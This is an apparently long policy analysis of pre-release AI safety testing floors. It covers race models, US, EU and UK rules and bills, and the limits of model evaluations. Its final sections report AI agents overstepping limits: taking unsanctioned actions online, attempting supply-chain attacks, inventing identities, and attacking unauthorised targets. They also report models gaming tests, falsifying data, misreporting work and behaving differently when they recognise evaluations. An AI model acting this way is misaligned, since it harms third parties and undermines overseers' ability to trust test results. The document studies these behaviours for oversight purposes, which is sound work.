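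More competitors strengthen the case for regulation. In the fast race with many firms, there are no longer conditions under which firms choose to be careful without regulation, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them will rush and win. But in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find that unsafe behaviour is much less common in simulations where some firms compete with and influence many others while most have only a few connections. A regulator may then be able to shift the whole industry by influencing a few well-connected firms. This probably helps little at the frontier, where a handful of companies all watch one another.

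### How diligent must the regulator be?

In the worked example, the chance of catching a skipper was given. In practice it depends on the inspector's effort, and the inspector has incentives too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the evolutionary race to include private regulators. The government licenses them, and every AI company must hire one, much as under the American proposals for licensed auditors. A regulator can invest in good evaluation tools, which give it a decent chance of catching an unsafe company, or save the money and catch nobody. The companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how safe to be.

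An unsafe company that gets caught must slow down, to half the speed of a safe one in the standard version of the model. It may still catch up and win. Bova and colleagues consider banning such companies outright but doubt that governments could do it, since Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced competition cases.

With these settings, a detection rate of about 60 per cent works best. If regulators catch fewer unsafe firms, firms keep rushing even when they would all be better off safe. If regulators catch many more, firms slow down even when the group would gain from speed. The best rate changes with the penalty and the other assumptions, so 60 per cent is not a target for a real regulator. As in the worked example, a lower detection rate requires a heavier penalty.

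Bova and colleagues focus more on how the government pays the regulators. In their model, offering regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails. Once good regulators appear, companies behave safely, so the regulators earn no bounties and stop paying for their expensive tools. The companies then go back to rushing.

A better scheme is to pay every regulator for each company it oversees and take the money back if it misses an unsafe one. In the standard version, good tools cost a regulator 1 more than bad ones, so the payment has to be a little over 1. This keeps many regulators diligent, but not all. It also requires a government that can discover for itself what the regulators missed, and Bova and colleagues concede that it may be difficult to learn the detection rate in time to correct a bad scheme.

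In the model, a government regulator deters unsafe behaviour more reliably than private regulators with the same detection rate, because it never stops investing in its tools. It also slows companies down in many cases where the risk is low. Private regulators mostly avoid this because they give up where they cannot deter anyone.

How much this overregulation matters depends on the assumed speed advantage. In one example from Bova and colleagues, ignoring safety makes a developer of language models about four times as fast and carries a 50 per cent risk of disaster. A rule would then mostly do harm, because at that speed rushing is better for the firms as a group unless the risk is above 75 per cent. But the rule in their example would hold back language models until they no longer confidently invent information. Skipping a few weeks of testing would save far less time. They also find that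 overregulation is no longer an important concern once harm to outsiders is large, for instance a fifth of the benefit of getting the technology early.

### A weak rule for only part of the supply chain

A floor that is too low might have no effect, but it can also make things worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this for the relationship between the maker of a general-purpose model and a company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two are business partners who share the revenue, so the result does not apply directly to competition between rival laboratories.

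In the simplest version, the maker first raises the model's safety to some level, and the adapter can then raise it further. Revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they share revenue equally and no law applies, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each earns 3/16 after costs.

Suppose the law requires a safety of 0.49, slightly less than the product already has, and makes only the adapter responsible. If the two still share revenue equally, the maker does best by adding nothing, because the adapter must reach 0.49 regardless. The adapter then does all the work, and its profit almost disappears. Laufer and colleagues also let the two bargain over the revenue. The adapter then agrees to give the maker about 88 per cent in return for the maker doing half the work. The adapter earns nothing, the maker earns almost twice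 as much as before, and the final safety level is 0.49, lower than it was without the law.

An equal requirement can remove the gain only when the floor is below the level of safety that the companies would have reached without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a floor exists whenever both companies get some share of the revenue. In simulations of 49,686 games in which companies also choose how well the model performs, the harm occurred when the floor was just below the unregulated level, and it mostly affected the adapter.

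Floors on both companies can do much better. If the maker must reach 0.5 and the adapter 1, the final safety level doubles to 1 and each company earns 1/4 instead of 3/16. Both would have preferred this outcome even without a law, but neither could rely on a promise, because once the maker had done its part, the adapter would have earned more by doing less than it had agreed. The law makes the agreement binding, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

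Both companies benefit partly because customers in the model pay for safety. Customers may well pay for a medical assistant that makes fewer mistakes, but they have less reason to pay for an AI system that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. A floor on that kind of safety could raise both companies' costs without increasing their revenue.

For rival laboratories, the closest equivalent is the worked example, where the law holds both firms to a promise to test. The part of Laufer and colleagues' work that applies best to them is the warning about where to place the rule. Testing only the finished products that companies build with a frontier model could give the model's developer a reason to do less.

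### Does the minimum become the maximum?

Once the law sets a sufficient amount of testing, careful developers might cut back to it. In the worked example, both firms do only the required half, but they would have done no testing without the law, so the floor still helped. Firms treating the minimum as a maximum does harm only if some of them would otherwise have done more.

Economists studied minimum quality standards long before AI, mostly for licensed professions and consumer goods. Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that quality tends to fall in markets where buyers cannot judge it, and that a minimum standard can then make society better off, though it doesn't always. He also found that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. In a later working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, but found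 that some of Leland's stronger conclusions, including that licensing is always desirable, fail under a different assumption about suppliers' costs.

These papers are mainly about whether a standard is worthwhile. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Uri Ronnen, 1991) models two firms that choose their quality and then compete on price. When a standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, the higher-quality firm improves too, because competition between similar products would push prices down. In the model, buyers gain from better products and stronger price competition.

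Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality*, say the standard finding is that a minimum benefits buyers of high-quality products. They show that this finding can fail when some firms cheat on their reputation for quality after an unexpected rise in costs. Tommaso Valletti, in *Minimum Quality Standards Under Cournot Competition* (2000), got the opposite result from Ronnen's by assuming that firms choose how much to sell instead of what price to charge. Under that assumption, even a mild standard makes society worse off overall.

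AI developers do some of both, since they set prices but can serve only as many customers as their computing power allows, so it's unclear which of these results fits them better. A more basic difference is that all of these models assume buyers want quality. AI buyers do want reliability, so a floor on reliability testing would probably leave developers competing to exceed it. But buyers get little from tests for dangers to other people, so developers are much more likely to stop at the floor on those tests.

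A government test could also weaken the incentive to do more than it requires. If every model on the market has passed, a company that tested for twice as long may struggle to explain to customers what they gain from the extra testing. Publishing detailed results would help, because customers and insurers could then tell a narrow pass from a comfortable one.

The race model gives some reason for optimism. In it, a leader with a known lead went above the floor because the floor limited what its rival could do and the leader feared a disaster of its own. A company with that fear would use some of the room a floor gives it to take more care, but it would not do so if it expected others to bear the harm.

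### What the requirement must do

An equal requirement removes the gain from skipping tests only if it meets four conditions. The first is that the minimum must exceed what the least careful developer would do anyway. If the two developers in the earlier example would otherwise test for two weeks and eight weeks, a minimum of two weeks changes nothing. A minimum of five weeks cuts the less careful developer's head start from six weeks to three, and only a minimum of eight weeks removes it. To set the minimum, a regulator would need to know how long each developer tests now.

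The requirement also has to cover the tests that developers gain most by skipping. These are slow, expensive tests whose results customers never notice, such as the more elaborate tests for misuse. If the law required only quick automated tests, developers would pass them and still save time by skipping the slow ones.

The requirement also needs enforcement, with an expected penalty larger than the gain from skipping tests. The invented company lost between $240 million and $5.3 billion by finishing its tests, so a regulator that caught half of all violations would need a penalty of at least $480 million and perhaps more than $10 billion. A regulator that could block a release would not have to guess this figure, provided it could tell whether the developer had done the tests properly.

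Finally, the rule has to apply to every serious rival. If it applied to only one of the two firms in the worked example, that firm would test and earn 5, while its rival skipped testing and earned 70. The firm under the rule would earn 25 less than it would with no law, so it would have good reason to lobby against the law or move elsewhere. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a large enough lead chooses full safety whatever the others do, so a floor can exempt developers that are far behind without much harm, but not one that is close to the front.

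## What do existing rules and current proposals require before release?

In early December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or Britain required every frontier developer to pass the same outside tests before releasing a model. American developers let government testers examine their models by agreement, and three states have passed laws that rely mainly on disclosure. The EU requires testing but lets developers decide much of how to do it. Several bills in the US Congress go further, and one would create something close to a testing floor.

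A rule removes the advantage of skipping tests only if it holds rival developers to the same tests and the same pass mark, and lets none of them opt out. The table compares the main rules and bills on these points. The NSA is the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service.

| | Compulsory? | Who tests? | Can a release be blocked? | Time limit | Does it reach internal deployment? |
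|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No | CAISI, with other US agencies | No | None announced | Only in part: CAISI has tested some unreleased models |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | US agencies | No | Access for up to 30 days | No |
| White House Accord | No | The developer and an outside auditor | No | None | Partly: controls apply during training |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes | Mainly the developer | No | None | Partly, in California |
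| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is, the Code is optional | The developer, plus outside evaluators under the Code | Yes, by the European Commission | No fixed period | Mostly not |
| UK AISI testing | No | UK AISI | No | None | No |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Yes | NSA | Yes | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Apparently not |
| Senate draft | Yes | In dispute | Yes | No published text | No published text |
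| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Independent auditors | Only in an emergency | No wait before release | Yes, in an emergency |

### Testing by agreement

The agreements with CAISI let the government test a model before and after its public release. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. But NIST describes the purpose as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI finds a serious weakness, the developer still decides whether to fix it and when to release the model.

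A single government tester could give every company the same tests, but CAISI doesn't have agreements with every company. Meta was not among the five that Tom's Hardware listed in May. The agreements can also change with the government's priorities. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to suit the Trump administration. A House draft from June 2026 would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Any standards CAISI wrote would still be voluntary.

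President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), opened a second voluntary route. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before this early access, although some press accounts place them directly before public release.

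The 30 days are also a maximum, whereas a testing floor needs a minimum. A developer that gave the government three days would still be within the order's terms. An earlier draft, which the White House rejected in May, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping with biological weapons would not qualify for review on that ground.

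Officials had 60 days to work out the details, and on 4 August they went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and others at the White House. The companies agreed to the arrangement, but the government does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to check that their rivals test thoroughly, though there may be good security reasons for keeping a cyber benchmark classified.

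The order rules out compulsory clearance of new models but leaves the government's other legal powers intact. The export controls that officials placed on Fable 5 that month also covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and effectively kept both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen their security. OpenAI then worked closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini.

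A company that has watched the government remove a rival's product has a strong reason to volunteer for testing, so the testing may be less voluntary in practice than it is formally. But nobody has said what a model must do to avoid being removed as Anthropic's was. Without a known standard for passing, a developer can't work out how much testing it needs to avoid an order, and it may conclude that good relations with officials matter more.

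The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord.

Each signatory to the accord promises to monitor its models during training and deployment and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports. The accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise even if one hired a much more lenient auditor than the other. The auditor also mainly examines whether the company's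 controls work, rather than testing what a particular model can do before it goes on sale.

The companies promised to meet and develop shared standards, which might make their testing more similar. They also agreed that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). If Congress codified these steps without adding anything, audits would be compulsory, but models still wouldn't have to pass any test.

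### State laws and the EU

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the thinking behind California's SB 53, the first of the three. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Lawmakers hoped to collect evidence about the risks before committing to detailed rules.

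SB 53 covers more of what happens inside a company than most other measures do, because large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But it doesn't set a minimum amount of testing, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the invented example of a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, finishing six weeks of tests cost at least $240 million. A $1 million fine would not change that company's decision, though the embarrassment of being caught making a false statement might.

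The EU's AI Act requires developers to test general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can run all of the tests themselves, but they must use state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

Independent experts delivered the Code of Practice to the European Commission in July 2025, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test their models as well. They can skip this if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. Both exceptions are reasonable, since there are few qualified evaluators and many new models differ little from the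 last. But they also let a developer in a hurry argue that it can skip outside testing, because the developer makes the first judgement on whether its model is similar enough.

Signing the Code is optional. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements, but it can choose another way to meet them and may test less than its rivals.

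The Act does let the Commission block a model, by requiring the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were due to begin in August 2026. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. That is more than the lowest estimate of what six weeks of tests would cost the invented company, but less than the highest, $5.3 billion.

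But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. If it cuts its tests short, the Commission has to discover this and act, probably after the model is on sale and has customers. The duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so a model used only inside an American laboratory mostly falls outside them.

Britain has no comparable law, and a developer that declined UK AISI's tests would break no rule.

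### A 30-day review by the NSA

The American AI Security Act is the bill that comes closest to a testing floor. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. The Commerce Department would write regulations for the models the bill covers. Before releasing such a model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, the developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

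The review would last 30 days, and the NSA could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. MeriTalk reports that deployment would then generally depend on whether the developer had carried out the NSA's recommendations. Gottheimer wants the government to do the review because he thinks private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances.

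One agency, the NSA, would test every covered model, and their developers couldn't opt out. To pass, a developer would have to meet whatever recommendations the NSA made about its particular model, so it couldn't know in advance what would be enough, and a rival might get easier ones. This flexibility has advantages because models differ, but developers would face equal requirements only if the regulations or the agency's practice made the recommendations consistent.

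How much of a head start the bill would remove depends on whether developers can keep testing during the NSA's review and how long the review takes. In the earlier example, two developers finish training on the same day, and one wants to test for eight weeks and the other for two. If both can submit their models immediately and test during the review, the hasty developer has to wait 30 days and the careful one finishes after 56, so the head start shrinks from 42 days to 26. If the NSA takes the full 60 days to review both models, the head start disappears, because the careful developer finishes its tests during the wait.

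Now suppose the NSA accepts a model only once the developer has finished its own safety tests. The hasty developer submits after 14 days and releases after 44, while the careful one submits after 56 and releases after 86. The head start is 42 days, the same as without the law. The bill requires developers to supply information about their safety tests, so the regulations would need to specify whether a developer can submit a model before finishing them.

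Another weakness is that the bill lets a developer deploy its model if the NSA fails to complete the review on time. The clause prevents an understaffed agency from keeping a product off the market indefinitely, a risk that would give companies good reason to oppose the bill. But it also means that a developer whose review stalls can release on the last day with no recommendations to carry out, while a rival whose review finished on time may need weeks to fix what the NSA found. A developer might then gain by answering the agency's questions slowly, unless the regulations paused the deadline while the NSA waited for answers.

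Even if a review were missed, every covered model would stay off the market for the same minimum time. This would reduce the reward for rushing, but it wouldn't make anyone safer if nobody used the time for testing.

The bill's list of dangers is also fairly short. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to exceed its instructions and misreport its work. The list covers neither fault unless it contributes to a cyberattack or a weapon. Under the bill, developers could still save time by testing less for such behaviour, although customers give them some reason not to.

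### Who can stop a release, and when

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are leading negotiations on a different bill, which would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The article relays a Reuters report based mostly on unnamed sources. The bill would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. By mid-September there was no published text, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, and Cruz has spoken mainly of biological and nuclear threats.

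A duty of care would not set the amount of testing, since two companies could honestly disagree about how much care is enough. The power to block a model would do more. The Senate draft would let the government block a model first, and the company could then go to federal court. The draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress in October would instead require the government to go to court first and prove a near-term risk of very serious harm.

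When a head start is valuable, it matters a great deal whether a developer can sell its model while a court hears the case. If a case took six weeks, the Senate plan would keep the model off the market for that time unless the court stepped in earlier. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could presumably sell it in the meantime, unless the government got an emergency ruling. Anthropic's draft protects companies better against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it would also usually let a developer that released a poorly tested model keep its head start.

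The FRONTIER Act takes a third approach, based on audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the summer of 2026. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) describes an earlier draft, in which auditors would examine the developer's published safety framework under the Commerce Department's supervision. OpenAI supports the bill.

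An audit can reveal that a company is generally careless, but developers don't have to wait for one before releasing a model. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power applies only where a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The bill therefore covers much more of a developer's internal work than the American AI Security Act does, but only in circumstances that a hasty developer would rarely expect to face.

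Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with models already in use. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but a system offered to others must also have earned its company at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

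The bill would impose a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, or up to $840 million over six weeks. That is of the same order as the commercial gains at stake, unlike California's token penalty. But the bill doesn't require testing. It might not even have applied to the breach that prompted it, because it covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents in structured testing, and the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

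### What the companies have asked for

Some developers have asked for more regulation than they now face. In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed certifying frontier models much as regulators certify aircraft. Taken literally, this would be a complete testing floor, since an airline can't carry passengers in an aircraft that has failed or skipped certification. The draft bill his company circulated in October is considerably milder, as it lets developers release a model without prior government approval.

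In a request published on 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for common testing protocols, independent assessment and compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates", which are tests of whether a model behaves as intended that it would have to pass before release. It also wanted developers to be required to monitor their models for misbehaviour and give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

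Common protocols would give every developer the same tests, and a release gate would set the standard for passing them. OpenAI's list would also cover the faults that the NSA review largely leaves out. Whether this creates a common floor depends on who decides that a model has passed. If each company decides for itself, one in a hurry to release could judge its own model too leniently.

OpenAI also wants the states to act first and Congress to follow. It backed four California bills on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and protecting children who use chatbots. Governor Newsom had signed two of them the day before.

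Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested in July that the industry fund its own standards body. He compared it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

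The comparison with stockbrokers supports the idea only if the new body has similar legal backing. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to the authority, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a government commission. A broker who finds the rules inconvenient can't resign and keep trading. An association of AI developers without that backing could write excellent tests and still lose a member when the tests mattered most. It might also face the competition law problem that Felstead describes, because rivals would be agreeing on when to release their products.

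Elon Musk proposed that developers test each other's models before release, and wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Rivals have the skill to do this and a strong incentive to look for faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find. Each would also learn how far ahead the others were, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing this made teams less careful. This result suggests that Musk's plan would be safer with a fixed minimum standard for all developers.

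In September, Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Anthropic plans to provide them with desks, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman quickly committed OpenAI to the same. Evaluators who work in the building are much more likely than a distant regulator to notice that a team has dropped a test to meet a launch date, which would make a mandatory testing floor easier to enforce. But access alone mostly produces information. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the faults testers find.

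### Prospects in the next Congress

Any bill this Congress has not passed will lapse when the next Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill less than eight weeks before that date, so they will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Lieu hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models. Senator Bernie Sanders and others want to pause advanced AI development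 until a new safety agency exists, which would limit the pace of development rather than set a testing floor.

But Trump can veto any of these. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to send him one. To override his veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, about 31 Republicans in the House. His administration has so far preferred voluntary measures, and he could cite the accord as proof that they work. A compulsory test probably needs either his support or another incident serious enough to change many Republican votes. His support is possible, since some Republicans have sponsored such bills and the accord he signed allows for later legislation.

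Supporters also have to agree on how far a federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan now wants to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November. She would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

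Her version would matter for testing even if Congress required none. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and states may act faster than Congress. If a large state such as California required developers to pass a test before release, they would probably test the model they release nationwide, since few would want to withhold their best model from Californian customers or maintain a separate version for them.

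## Can a test tell a careful developer from a careless one?

A law can require every developer to pass the same test, but evaluators see only how a model behaves during the test, not how much work the developer did to make it safe. Some careless developers will pass because their models happen to be harmless, and a regulator need not worry about those. Others will pass because the test missed a danger, and they will have saved the time it takes to look for it. Developers can therefore still compete by skipping safety work if the test doesn't detect its absence, much as a law that required half of the safety work left firms competing to skip the rest.

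OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains many examples of the difficulty. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. This one combines OpenAI's results with those of UK AISI and several private evaluators.

### Finding out what a model can do

Evaluators can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once. Failing to get it to do so doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because the evaluators may not have tried hard enough.

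Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 problems in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with strong protections. OpenAI's own experts let Astra work for much longer, with up to 64 subagents sharing the task. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used browser, in a version that lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, it had adapted the attack to the official release.

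These long experiments informed OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. A regulator that had only Irregular's results might reasonably have put it in the lower class. The two groups attacked different targets, so time and computing power may not explain the whole difference. But UK AISI has also found that raising a test's limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears.

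Luck also affects the result when evaluators can make only a few attempts. UK AISI's simulated break-in to a company's network takes 32 steps, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a skilled human would need 20 hours to complete it. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If the model's true success rate is 20 per cent, evaluators with time for only three attempts would see it fail all three about half the time.

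Rare misbehaviour takes far more attempts to detect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. An evaluator who ran the task 100 times would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsified data.

### Dangers outside the test

UK AISI tests for risks including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. CAISI concentrates on risks to national security. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) considers CAISI's focus too narrow and wants independent institutes to also examine privacy and the reliability of information.

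Evaluators also can't easily write a test for a problem nobody has seen yet. In late July 2026, UK AISI was running a routine evaluation in which AI agents tried to solve cybersecurity challenges. It later found 19 cases, in 122 attempts, of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. As part of the attack, it created an account on the software-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no harm.

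UK AISI built a new test from recent incidents of this kind and ran it on Astra. The test gave Astra a difficult, simulated cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system. OpenAI reports that Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted by an open-source project. When UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more clearly, Astra went outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs.

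OpenAI had its own test for a similar fault. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a second, easier target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra would therefore have had a perfect score under a law that adopted OpenAI's test, but if the law had adopted the first version of UK AISI's test, that test would have recorded misconduct in 12 per cent of runs. With clearer instructions, Astra would have come close to a perfect score on that test too. OpenAI warns that Astra's result on its own test doesn't show that the model will respect every limit.

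### Training for the test and changing the model afterwards

A developer that knows what the test contains can train its model to pass without making it much safer in general. This can also happen by accident if the questions or their answers are in the training data. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known software flaws, even with very little reasoning. OpenAI suspects that this score is too high, because in one task the model failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different published flaw it had memorised. Prior exposure may therefore have made Astra look more dangerous than it is, whereas in a test of good behaviour it would make a model look safer.

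Evaluators can avoid some of this by writing tests after a model's training has finished. OpenAI did this for a test of whether a model looks for a way round a warning or a denied request. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for one in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Astra can't have practised on those particular tasks, so its lower rate is better evidence of a real improvement than a result from a familiar test would be.

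New tests are expensive, though, and they quickly become obsolete. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Once most models score near the top, a test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI retired several tests for this reason before Astra's release. It also dropped a biology test after some unfinished versions of the model inferred the number of correct answers from a variable's name.

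If the regulator publishes its tests, every developer knows the standard and can train its models to pass. Secret tests are harder to train for, but they leave developers unable to check on their rivals, as the White House's unpublished framework does. As a compromise, the regulator could publish the dangers it tests for and the scoring rules, but keep the tasks secret and replace them often.

A model can also change after the test. Evaluators often receive a nearly finished version, and the developer may later give the model new tools or build a different product on it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and by the end of the month had added a system card appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Evaluators can learn little about an agent that works unattended from testing how a model answers questions. The American AI Security Act would require a new review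 after a substantial modification, but its regulations would have to specify whether new software around an unchanged model counts as one.

### Models that recognise a test

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can sometimes see in it that a model has identified a possible test. If models behave better when they identify a possible test, the results will overstate how well they behave in ordinary use.

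In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. After the training, the model took covert actions in 0.4 per cent of test runs, down from 13 per cent. But it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and they found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

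The problem has since grown. When Apollo tested Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At Astra's highest effort level, the rate was 50.6 per cent. Because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being well behaved.

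OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and letting each model write the next step. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 per cent. Overall, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Without the cases in which either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 per cent. This suggests that awareness, at least when the models put it in writing, doesn't explain Astra's improvement.

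Tests don't always distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 was often aware of being evaluated and that its reasoning did not always show this. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated such awareness in an earlier model. It adds that the AI systems judging the model came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

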